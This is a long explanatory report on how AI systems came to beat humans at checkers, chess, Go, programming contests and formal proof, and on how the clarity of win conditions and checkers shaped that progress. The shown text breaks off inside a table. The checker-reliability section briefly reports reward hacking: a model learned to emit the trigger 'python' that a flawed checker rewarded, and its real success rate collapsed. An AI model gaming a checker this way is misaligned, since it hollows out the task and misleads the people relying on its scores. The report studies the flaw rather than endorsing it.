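# How AI came to beat humans at games, programming contests and formal proof, and what clear win conditions contributed

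## What counts as a clear win condition, and as beating humans

Since the 1990s, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have overtaken the best human players at one game after another. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Strong programs for poker and for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II appeared over the next few years. By 2026, AI systems were outscoring the finalists of leading programming contests. That November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with help from Claude, the company's AI model, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

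In each of these tasks, a rule set in advance determines whether an attempt succeeds. Some researchers think this is the main reason AI did so well at them. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to check. His evidence is that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to check, and that AI has now solved most of them. But he also notes that a hard-to-check benchmark would have difficulty becoming popular, so the sample largely leaves out the tasks that would test his law. His prediction also depends heavily on the condition that a task be possible to solve. Anyone can check the prime factors of a very large number with one multiplication, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to find them.

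### The rule and the procedure that applies it

A win condition is a rule, set in advance, for what counts as success on a task. A checker is a procedure that applies that rule to an attempt.

In chess the win condition is checkmate, which *Article 1* of the laws of FIDE, the international chess federation, defines as an attack on the king that leaves the opponent no legal move. In a programming contest, a program must give the right output within a time limit for every input the problem allows, and the checker is a set of hidden tests. In a machine-checked proof, the theorem must follow from the axioms, and the checker is a program that verifies each step, such as the one in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. At mathematical olympiads, the checkers are usually human graders.

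The procedure for checking a win can give a different result from the rule that defines one. For example, a contest program that fails only on an input nobody thought to test passes the checker without meeting the win condition.

### How AI systems make use of a checker

The oldest method is search, which means examining many possible continuations or candidate answers before choosing one. A chess program tries its own moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. If a line of play ends in checkmate, the rules determine its value. Most lines are too long to follow to the end, so the program also needs a way to estimate which side is better off in an unfinished position.

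A neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, can supply that estimate. Training changes those numbers little by little until the outputs improve. In reinforcement learning, the system tries different actions, and training adjusts it towards those that scored well. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the system plays against copies of itself. It needs no record of human games, because the rules supply all the feedback, and the system's opponents improve as it does.

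A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write text, including programs and proofs. A reasoning model is a language model with further training, much of it reinforcement learning, to write out long intermediate working before it answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe the usual training method. The model writes a group of answers to a problem, a checker marks each one 1 or 0, and the training procedure compares each mark with the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. After some rescaling, the procedure makes answers like the right ones more likely. If all eight are wrong, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, so even a perfect checker doesn't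 help with a problem that the model never solves, even by luck.

Test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering a problem, can matter as much as its training. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports the effects of both for a small language model on the 2025 problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main programming contest for school pupils. Specialised training raised the model's score from 130 points to 291. Repeatedly generating, evaluating and refining solutions then raised it to 468, above the 438.3 needed for a gold medal.

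### What makes one win condition clearer than another

An exact checker accepts every attempt that meets the win condition and rejects all others. The rules of chess are exact in this sense, but tests of computer programs are not. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of the checkers used to train language models, and found that tests tend to accept wrong programs while answer-matching rules tend to reject right answers. On a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, an attacker with repeated attempts found a repair known to be wrong that still passed the tests in 28.5 per cent of cases. A rule-based matcher for answers to mathematics problems rejected 10.4 per cent of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

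The kind of error matters more than the number of such errors, because random ones largely average out, while training amplifies any that the system can trigger at will. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, researchers reversed the marks on 40 per cent of the training questions, and the model's score on a mathematics test still rose from about 5 per cent to 72 per cent, compared with 76 per cent when the marks were clean. In another, the checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained the trigger "python". The model learned to produce the trigger, and its real success rate fell from 85.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

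Proof checkers are much closer to exact, although people have found bugs in them. After a series of such discoveries in 2026, Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) repeated the Lean developers' standing advice to run a proof through several independent checkers.

The amount of work needed for a single check also varies enormously. A computer can recognise checkmate in a tiny fraction of a second, which is why a program can play millions of games against itself. Most Lean proofs also take little computing power to check, but the very long ones that AI now produces take a lot. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's machine ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only on one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.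 People can sometimes do part of the work beforehand. Reading a stranger's program for errors is slow, but as Wei points out, somebody who has already written a good set of tests can check any number of programs quickly.

Feedback may be immediate or delayed. A chess game might last forty moves a side and give only one result, at the end. That result doesn't show which of the eighty moves decided the game, so a learning system needs a great many games to work that out. This is still fast compared with tasks outside games, such as Wei's example of a new diet, which takes a minute to propose and years to assess.

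Finally, meeting the win condition may be the goal itself or only a stand-in for it. In chess, checkmate is the goal. A player who delivers it with a legal move wins, and the game ends immediately under FIDE's *Article 5*. Hidden tests only stand in for a correct program. Similarly, a formal statement, meaning a theorem's claim written in a language such as Lean, stands in for what mathematicians had in mind and may not match it. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which reads that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and Lean would accept no proof of it. Other mistakes can make a hard theorem easy, and Lean will then correctly accept a proof of the wrong statement. The code may also leave out the intended theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290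 mathematical results with accompanying Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

### Five things that "beats humans" can mean

In this report, "superhuman" means better than the best human performers under stated conditions, including the time allowed, the equipment, the version of the rules and the choice of human opponents. A claim that leaves out these conditions is hard to assess.

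The simplest claim is that a system won a match. This is easy to understand and hard to dispute, but a match is a small sample. Two equally strong players who never drew would still produce a winner in about 69 per cent of six-game matches.

A rating draws on many more games. Chess and several other games use the Elo system, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If player A has the rating Ra and player B the rating Rb, A's expected score per game is

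E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a player rated 400 points above the opponent the exponent is −1, and E = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a gap of 800 points the exponent is −2, and E = 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over a hundred games the stronger player should therefore collect about 91 points in one case and 99 in the other. This is an expected score and not a chance of winning: 82 wins and 18 draws make 91 points, and so do 91 wins and 9 losses. After each game the system moves both ratings according to how far the result departed from the prediction.

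A rating measures a player's strength only relative to others in the same pool. If programs play only each other, their ratings do not show how they would fare against people.

In an exam or contest, everyone works on the same problems, so a system's score can be compared with every contestant's. Ginsburg reports that a system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 IOI problems, above the best human score of 498.27, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the pupils. The significance of such a win depends on who competed, and the IOI is for school pupils. The AtCoder World Tour Finals, held in Japan, bring together some of the strongest competitive programmers of any age. In the 2026 algorithm contest, an OpenAI system scored 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*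 (2026). It solved five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

An exam also has a maximum score, so a model can at most match a human who earns full marks. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, said that their models had earned full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Seven of the 666 human contestants also did, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026).

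A game is solved when someone has proved its result under perfect play. A claim of perfect play in a solved game is stronger than any of the claims above, because it covers every possible opponent. But perfect play may not produce any wins, because if the proved result is a draw, a flawless opponent will always draw.

A system can also beat humans by proving something no human had proved. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct within a day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This result compares the system with everyone who had tried since 1859, but nobody held the conditions equal. The system also did not work alone. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far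 outpaced me near the finish line", which leaves open how the two shared the work before that point. A single proof also gives no success rate over comparable problems.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

Match results and ratings measure how well a player does on average against the opponents it happened to meet, not how badly it could do against an opponent who knew its weaknesses.

Rock, paper, scissors shows the difference. Suppose a win adds one point and a loss subtracts one, and one player picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against people who always choose scissors, this player gains a quarter of a point per round on average. A second player, who picks each option a third of the time, breaks even on average against anyone, and so would rank below the first. But against someone who always chooses paper, the first player loses a quarter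 of a point per round on average, while the second still breaks even.

Exploitability puts a number on this. It is how much a strategy loses, on average, to the opponent best suited to beat it. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) measures the loss against the value of the game, which is what a player would get if both sides played perfectly:

exploitability of s = v* − v(s, b(s))

Here s is the strategy, b(s) is the opponent's best reply to it, v(s, b(s)) is the payoff of s against that reply, and v* is the value of the game. In rock, paper, scissors v* is 0, so the rock-heavy strategy has an exploitability of 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25 and the even one has 0. If the players have different roles, exploitability is averaged over them.

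Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best reply to the other. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero, but it may win less from weak opponents than a strategy aimed at their mistakes. *StratFormer* (2026) points out that such a strategy can become highly exploitable if its model of the opponent is wrong.

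Exploitability is hard to compute in a large game because the best reply depends on every possible situation. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker, has roughly 10^160 decision points. Researchers instead compute a lower bound by building an opponent that searches for good replies in a limited way and measuring how much it wins. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) applied such a test to programs from that year's main computer poker competition. The programs that had finished second and third were more exploitable than a player who folds, or gives up, every hand. A player who always folds loses an average of three quarters of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, while some of the programs lost more than three big blinds per hand. The second- and third-place programs had ranked so high because none of their opponents was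 built to find their weaknesses.

A lower bound can prove that a strategy is weak but not that it is safe. When the developers of the poker program DeepStack ran the same kind of test on it, the attacking opponent lost heavily. *DeepStack* (2017) concludes that either the program was much less exploitable than its predecessors or finding its weaknesses would take a more sophisticated attack.

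## Checkers and chess: deep search by fast machines

Computers overtook the best human players of checkers and chess mainly by search. Programmers had to write down what they and expert players knew about good positions so that a program could evaluate positions in unfinished games.

### Looking ahead

Suppose White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and a program has scored each of the nine resulting positions, with higher scores better for White.

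| White's move | Black's first reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 8 | 1 |

Move B can lead to the highest number, 9, but only if Black chooses badly. A competent opponent picks the reply with the lowest number, so B is worth 2. White's best move is A, which guarantees 3. This method is called minimax search. In a deeper search, the program repeats the same step level by level, working back from the final positions to the current one.

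Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer as minimax with less work. After the program examines move A, White can be sure of at least 3. The first reply to B leads to a 2, so B can't be worth more than 2, and the program skips the other two replies. It drops C after one reply for the same reason, and so looks at five positions instead of nine. If it had examined the moves in the order C, B, A, and left Black's best reply until last each time, it would have looked at all nine. Because the saving depends on the order, good programs try the most promising moves first.

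The saving grows quickly with depth. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking eight moves ahead, four by each side, leads to 35⁸, or about 2.3 trillion, final positions. With perfect ordering, alpha-beta pruning needs only

35⁴ + 35⁴ − 1 ≈ 3 million

of them. To establish the value of a position, the program must show that White can get at least that much. It needs just one good move for White at each of White's four turns, but it must consider all 35 replies at each of Black's, which makes 35⁴ lines. It must also show that Black can stop White from getting more, which takes another 35⁴. One line belongs to both sets, so the total is one less. In the small example above, the same sum is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. A program with good ordering can therefore look about twice as far ahead for the same amount of work.

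After eight moves most chess games are still far from over, and the program needs an evaluation function, a formula that estimates which side is better off. The simplest version counts material, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Longer versions add up many features:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measures a feature of the position, such as the shelter around a king, and each w is the weight given to it. The formula is the programmers' guess at who is likely to win, not part of the win condition, and it can be badly wrong depending on where the search stops. If the last move searched is a queen taking a defended pawn, a count of material includes the extra pawn but not the loss of the queen on the next move. Programs therefore search further whenever captures are still pending.

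### Chinook and Marion Tinsley

In 1963 a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, a pioneer of machine learning, won a single game against a capable player. According to *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), by Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, people exaggerated this win into a claim that computers had "solved" checkers. Most researchers turned to chess.

Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began work on Chinook, a checkers program, in 1989. The next year Chinook finished second to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in the US championship, which earned it the right to challenge him. Tinsley had lost only three to five games since 1950 (the group's own counts vary). The American and English federations did not want a computer playing for a human title, but Tinsley wanted the match, so he resigned his title and agreed to play anyway. The federations then created a separate man-machine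 championship.

Chinook and Tinsley played in London in August 1992, and Tinsley won by four games to two, with 33 draws. Three of Chinook's losses came from mistakes in the opening, and the fourth was a forfeit in a drawn position. Chinook already looked at least 19 ply ahead (a ply is one move by one player), and the group's experiments suggested that deeper search would help little. A faster computer added two ply for the rematch, but the group put much of its effort into improving Chinook's knowledge of the game. It obtained a large library of published openings from another programmer, Martin Bryant, and used Chinook to check it, which led to corrections in several hundred positions. The group also studied cases where Chinook stopped searching too early. One kind of exchange, in which a player gives up one piece and captures two, caused about half of these errors. The group worked out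 eight million versions of it in advance and stored the results in a table for Chinook to use during play.

The rematch took place in Boston in August 1994. After six draws Tinsley withdrew because of ill health, and the following week doctors diagnosed cancer. He died in April 1995. Chinook took the title by forfeit, which made it the first program to win a human world championship in any game. In *World Checkers Champion*, Schaeffer (2019) calls the victory "bittersweet".

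Chinook's other games are better evidence that it had become superhuman. In 1992 it lost 7 of 99 tournament and match games. In 1994 and 1995 it played 152 games against masters and grandmasters and 44 against other programs, and lost one. Schaeffer and colleagues judge that by 1996 it was much stronger than any human player. But later games could not show whether it would have beaten Tinsley, which was one reason they tried to solve checkers.

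### Proving that checkers is a draw

A game can be solved to different degrees. An ultra-weak solution establishes the result of perfect play, but not necessarily how to achieve it. A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves the result from the starting position. A strong solution gives the result for every position that can arise, including those that perfect players would never reach. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, far too many to store, so Schaeffer's group aimed for a weak solution.

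They worked from both ends of the game. The backward part began with the 120 positions that have a single piece on the board, all wins for the side with the piece. It then moved to the 6,972 positions with two pieces, those with three, and so on. A position is a win if at least one move leads to a loss for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent. Captures always lead to a position with fewer pieces, whose value the computer has already worked out. When no further wins or losses turn up, the remaining positions are draws. Every value follows from the rules, so the method uses no evaluation function.

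The group had finished the database for eight pieces by 1996, after seven years of computing, and stopped because the rest of the problem was too hard. When they started again in 2001, faster computers repeated the seven years' work in a month. By 2005 the database held every position with up to ten pieces, about 39 trillion in all, compressed into 237 gigabytes. These are fewer than one in ten million of the positions in checkers, but they were enough because players must capture whenever they can, which clears the board quickly and takes most lines of play into the database.

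The forward part started from the opening position. One program, the manager, kept a growing tree of moves and replies and sent other computers the positions whose values would most help the proof. Each computer first ran an alpha-beta search with Chinook for about 15 seconds. If that proved nothing, it spent another 100 seconds on a different kind of search, designed to find proofs. Either search could settle a position's value by reaching positions in the database.

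The manager used Chinook's evaluation function to decide where to look. At first it treated any position scoring above a modest threshold as a win, and any scoring equally far below zero as a loss, which produced a rough outline of a proof. It then raised the threshold in steps and filled in the gaps, until only proven wins and losses counted. The guesses saved a great deal of work, but the finished proof did not depend on them.

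The result was a draw, as grandmasters had expected for decades. The forward search covered roughly 10¹⁴ positions, a tiny part of the game. As with alpha-beta pruning, a proof that Black can't lose needs only one good move at each of Black's turns, but every reply by White, and the same holds with the colours reversed. Tournament games begin with three randomly chosen moves, which gives about 300 openings, and the group had to solve just 19 of them. The longest line they analysed ran to 154 ply, not counting the moves covered by the final searches and the database.

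Such a long computation could contain errors. The group checked its results for consistency, and other people independently verified some components. Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that a wrong value 40 ply into the game would be very unlikely to change the result at the start, since it would have to affect every choice along the way. This is a good probabilistic argument, but it gives less certainty than a proof in which a separate program has checked every step.

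When a search shows that several moves lead to a draw, the rules give no reason to prefer one. The Chinook group therefore made the program choose the draws in which a human was most likely to go wrong. In a 1994 test match against Derek Oldbury, who had become the official world champion after Tinsley resigned the title, Chinook won three games that it had already announced as draws. The databases also served as a checker, in this report's sense, at the 1994 US championship, where officials used them to settle a game between Tinsley and Elbert Lowder. Tinsley was trying to win, but the position was a proven draw.

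Chess is far out of reach of this method because it has somewhere between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, while checkers has only about the square root of that number. Chess programs had to rely on their evaluation functions throughout the middle of the game.

### Deep Blue against Garry Kasparov

Deep Blue first played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game, the first time a world champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. Kasparov then studied its weaknesses and won the match 4–2, with three wins and two draws in the remaining five games.

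The Deep Blue that returned in May 1997 was an IBM supercomputer with 480 custom chess chips. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, writes in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that he had wanted to see what would happen if he made one of the best earlier chess machines a thousand times faster. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), IBM put the new machine's speed at roughly 200 million positions per second, twice that of the year before. At that speed, it could search 36 billion positions in a three-minute move. With 35 moves per position, that is not quite enough to cover seven ply without pruning, but enough to cover twelve with perfect pruning. Deep Blue also searched some forcing lines well beyond its normal depth.

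After the 1996 defeat, the team made Deep Blue faster and redesigned its evaluation function, increasing the number of features from about 6,400 to more than 8,000 and setting many of the weights by hand. IBM also hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to work full time on testing the machine and improving its chess knowledge. Benjamin had beaten a small version of Deep Blue 2–0 before the first match. Because speed and knowledge improved together, the 1997 result doesn't show how much each contributed.

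Kasparov won the first game and Deep Blue won the second. The next three were draws. In the sixth, Kasparov made a well-known opening mistake on his seventh move and resigned after 19 moves, which gave Deep Blue the match 3½–2½.

Kasparov's complaint was about the second game. Instead of making a queen move that won material, Deep Blue moved its bishop to e4, which kept the gains and gave Kasparov no active play in return. He thought only the world's top players could find such a move. Yet at the end of the same game, Deep Blue missed that Kasparov could force a draw by perpetual check, an endless series of attacks on the king. Kasparov missed it too and resigned. After the third game, he suggested that human players might have been choosing moves for the machine.

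Schaeffer and Plaat explain both moves by the depth of the search. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move, compared with its usual three. As it searched deeper, its score for the queen move fell, because the move won material but gave Kasparov good play in exchange. Deep Blue could search deep enough to find this, but the perpetual check lay a few ply beyond its reach.

IBM denied that anyone had intervened during play. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, the company said people had changed the program only between games, to correct faults that had shown up, as the rules allowed. But IBM refused Kasparov a rematch and dismantled the machine, and only then released the detailed logs he had asked for. Suspicion persisted as a result, though nobody has produced evidence of cheating. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, stresses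 the work between games and describes his opponent as a machine together with a team of programmers and chess experts.

Deep Blue's 1997 win did not establish that it was the stronger player. The match had only six games, and Kasparov lost one by resigning a drawn position and another through an opening mistake. Across the 1996 and 1997 matches, he scored 6½ points to Deep Blue's 5½, although the 1996 machine was weaker.

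### Chess after 1997

Later matches showed that computers had become stronger than the best human players. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title in 2000, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew matches with two programs in 2003. In 2005 the machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten players, 5½–½. Deep Fritz then beat Kramnik 4–2 in 2006, running on an ordinary computer that examined about 8 million positions per second, a small fraction of Deep Blue's rate. By then better software had more than made up for the slower hardware. No reigning world champion has since played a serious match against a leading program on equal terms.

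Chess programs, usually called engines, kept improving. Stockfish, a free engine written by volunteers, has been among the strongest for more than a decade. Until 2020 its evaluation function was a formula that people wrote and tuned over huge numbers of test games. That August its developers added a small neural network, based on a design that Yu Nasu had published in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The network's input is a list of which pieces stand on which squares. A move changes only a few entries in that list, so Stockfish updates the sums in the network's first layer instead of recalculating them all. This makes the network fast enough to evaluate millions of positions per second on an ordinary processor.

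The developers trained the first such networks on positions that Stockfish had already scored by searching, so a single quick evaluation included some of what had previously taken a search to find. In 2023 they removed the old formula altogether, leaving the network in place of the handwritten chess knowledge. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, the same basic method used in the 1990s.

The best chess engines have ratings of around 3,600 on lists compiled from games between engines. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014. These ratings are on different scales, because the engines on the lists play only each other. The compilers chose the starting point of the engine scale, and the engines' ratings also depend on the hardware, the time allowed and the openings they have to play. If the scales were the same, Carlsen at his peak could expect to draw about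 one game in 30 and lose the rest. Engines are clearly far stronger than people, but the size of the gap in rating points is not known.

For some years a person working with an engine could beat an engine alone. In 2005 a website held a tournament open to teams with any mix of people and computers. Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using several ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Their skill lay in deciding which positions to examine further and which engine to trust. Engines are now much stronger, so this result is a poor guide to the present. The closest thing to a current test is correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation allows engines. Nearly all games at the top level are now draws. Human help may no longer add anything, or its benefit may rarely show because a well-used engine hardly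 ever loses.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

People supplied the knowledge in Deep Blue's evaluation function. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by self-play, without any human games, which raised the possibility that people might learn from the machine instead. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human concepts in its neural network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have.

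Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of these lists. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred from a position with lines it had considered and rated lower. They then looked for a direction that used as few of the numbers as possible and along which the preferred line scored at least as high as the others at every step.

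This produced many candidates, most of them useless or already familiar. The researchers first filtered them by whether they could be taught to another program. For each concept, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that usually disagreed with the final one about positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Requiring that the weaker version not already know the concept removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers then filtered for novelty, keeping a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games reconstructed it better than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts.

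Four leading players then tried to learn the remaining concepts. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first solved four puzzles for each concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, without any explanation in words, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

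All four players improved. One went from 0 correct out of 12 to 5 out of 12, and the player with the best initial score went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. In total, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle a grandmaster placed a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first played it two squares further, to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it back to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king, so several moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost.

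The study was small and had no comparison group of players who studied other difficult positions. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and that the lesson may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters learned to agree with AlphaZero more often in certain kinds of position, but the study did not test whether they won more games afterward.

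## Go: learning by playing against itself

When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, the best Go programs still lost to strong amateurs who gave them a large head start. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of the opponent's connected stones by filling every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board at the end. White gets extra points to compensate for moving second. In the AlphaGo matches White got 7.5, and the half point ruled out a tie.

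### Why the chess method failed

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) attributes the difficulty of Go to its enormous search space and the difficulty of evaluating positions. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess. To look eight moves ahead, alpha-beta pruning with perfect move ordering must examine 250⁴ + 250⁴ − 1 positions, or about 7.8 billion. That is about 2,600 times as many as in chess, and a game of Go often lasts 200 moves or more.

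The lack of an evaluation function was at least as serious a problem. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by counting pieces. In Go all the stones are alike, and a stone's worth depends on whether its group will survive, which may depend on stones on the far side of the board. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, no scientist managed to write down rules of thumb that worked, and programs had to learn them from game records or self-play.

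In 2006 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which doesn't need an evaluation function. To assess a position, the program plays the game out to the end with fast, largely random moves, and the rules of Go determine the winner. It repeats this thousands of times, records how often each early move led to a win, and increasingly tries the moves with the best records. But the results of these games are a poor guide to what would happen if both sides played carefully. By 2013 Crazy Stone could beat a professional who gave it a four-stone head start, but no program could beat a professional on equal terms.

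### TD-Gammon

Backgammon had posed a similar problem. Each turn begins with one of 21 possible dice rolls, and each roll allows about 20 moves, so there are some 400 possibilities per turn, too many for a program to search far ahead. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, addressed this with TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself.

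The network chose the moves for both sides. After each move, training shifted its previous estimate of the outcome towards the new one. If the network gave White a 50 per cent chance before a move and 60 per cent after it, training raised the 50 per cent estimate a little. At the end of the game, training used the actual result instead of a new estimate. The only outside information therefore came from the rules, and over many games its influence spread back from the final positions to the opening.

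Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reports that a backgammon network given only the positions of the pieces reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games, about as good as his earlier program, which had learned from expert games. The versions that became famous also used features he had designed by hand. MIT's course notes, *TD-Gammon*, put the program's training at 1.5 million games. In 1991 the first version lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point. These results show that TD-Gammon was close to the best human players, but not that it was superhuman.

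Experts still learned from TD-Gammon. For 30 years nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 in the same risky way. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move, a few top players tried it successfully, and the old one almost disappeared from tournaments.

Tesauro expected chess and Go to be harder to learn through self-play than backgammon, where the dice force a program into a wide variety of positions. In a game without chance, a program that plays itself may see only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work within that range. He thought such games would need another source of randomness. Over the next two decades, self-play programs for Go reached only a weak amateur level.

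### AlphaGo against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with two neural networks. DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, using 30 million examples, according to the World Economic Forum (2017). The policy network then played against copies of itself, and training made it more likely to choose the winning side's moves. The second network, the value network, learned from the results of such games to predict the winner from a given position. During a match, the policy network narrowed the search to plausible moves, and the value network judged the positions the search reached. AlphaGo averaged that judgement with the result of quickly playing the game out to the end, which was the older way to judge a position.

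In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil. No program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go on equal terms before, and according to Silver and colleagues, people had thought this was at least a decade away. Fan won two of five unofficial games played at a faster pace. Go Magic, a Go teaching site, describes AlphaGo's play at this stage as often recognisably human, with established openings, cautious choices and some missed opportunities. Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, expected to beat AlphaGo easily.

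DeepMind enlarged both networks and trained them further before the match with Lee in Seoul in March 2016. Each side had two hours per game, followed by three extra periods of one minute each. AlphaGo won four of the five games, losing only the fourth.

Move 37 of the second game became the most famous of the match. AlphaGo, playing Black, placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth. Players had long avoided this because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the side. The policy network estimated about a one in 10,000 chance that a human expert would play the move, but the search rated it highly enough for AlphaGo to choose it. Some commentators at first thought it was a mistake. The stone later proved useful in fights elsewhere on the board, and Lee resigned after 211 moves.

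In the fourth game, Lee was behind when he wedged a white stone between two black ones in the centre at move 78. The policy network had also rated this move very unlikely. AlphaGo answered badly, and according to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, its estimate of its chances did not fall until about move 87. It then played several plainly poor moves and resigned. Later analysis found replies that would have defeated Lee's wedge, so he seems to have won by finding a move that the search had neglected. Researchers have since found whole strategies that regularly beat strong Go programs.

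Five games against one player are little evidence of overall superiority, and Lee was no longer the top-ranked player. The next version, AlphaGo Master, removed most of the doubt. In January 2017 it won all 60 of its fast online games against leading professionals. If the professionals had had even a 10 per cent chance of winning each game, the probability of it winning all 60 would have been 0.9⁶⁰, or about one in 550. That May it won all three of its slower games against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player.

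### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

AlphaGo first learned from human games. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The program began with random moves and learned only from self-play. For any position, its single network outputs a probability p for each move and a value v between −1 and 1, where 1 means that the player to move is certain to win.

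The program chooses a move by running simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows a path down a growing tree of moves and replies. At every position on the way, it takes the move a with the highest total of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(ΣN) / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a. P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of simulations that have taken it, and ΣN is the total of these counts over all moves from that position. The second part of the formula is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves with a high P(a) and shrinks as the search tries them. The constant c controls how much the search explores.

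Suppose c is 1, there are only three legal moves, and 64 simulations have passed through the position. The square root of 64 is 8, which gives these totals:

| Move | Q | P | N | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.6 | 39 | 0.6 × 8 / 40 = 0.12 | 0.32 |
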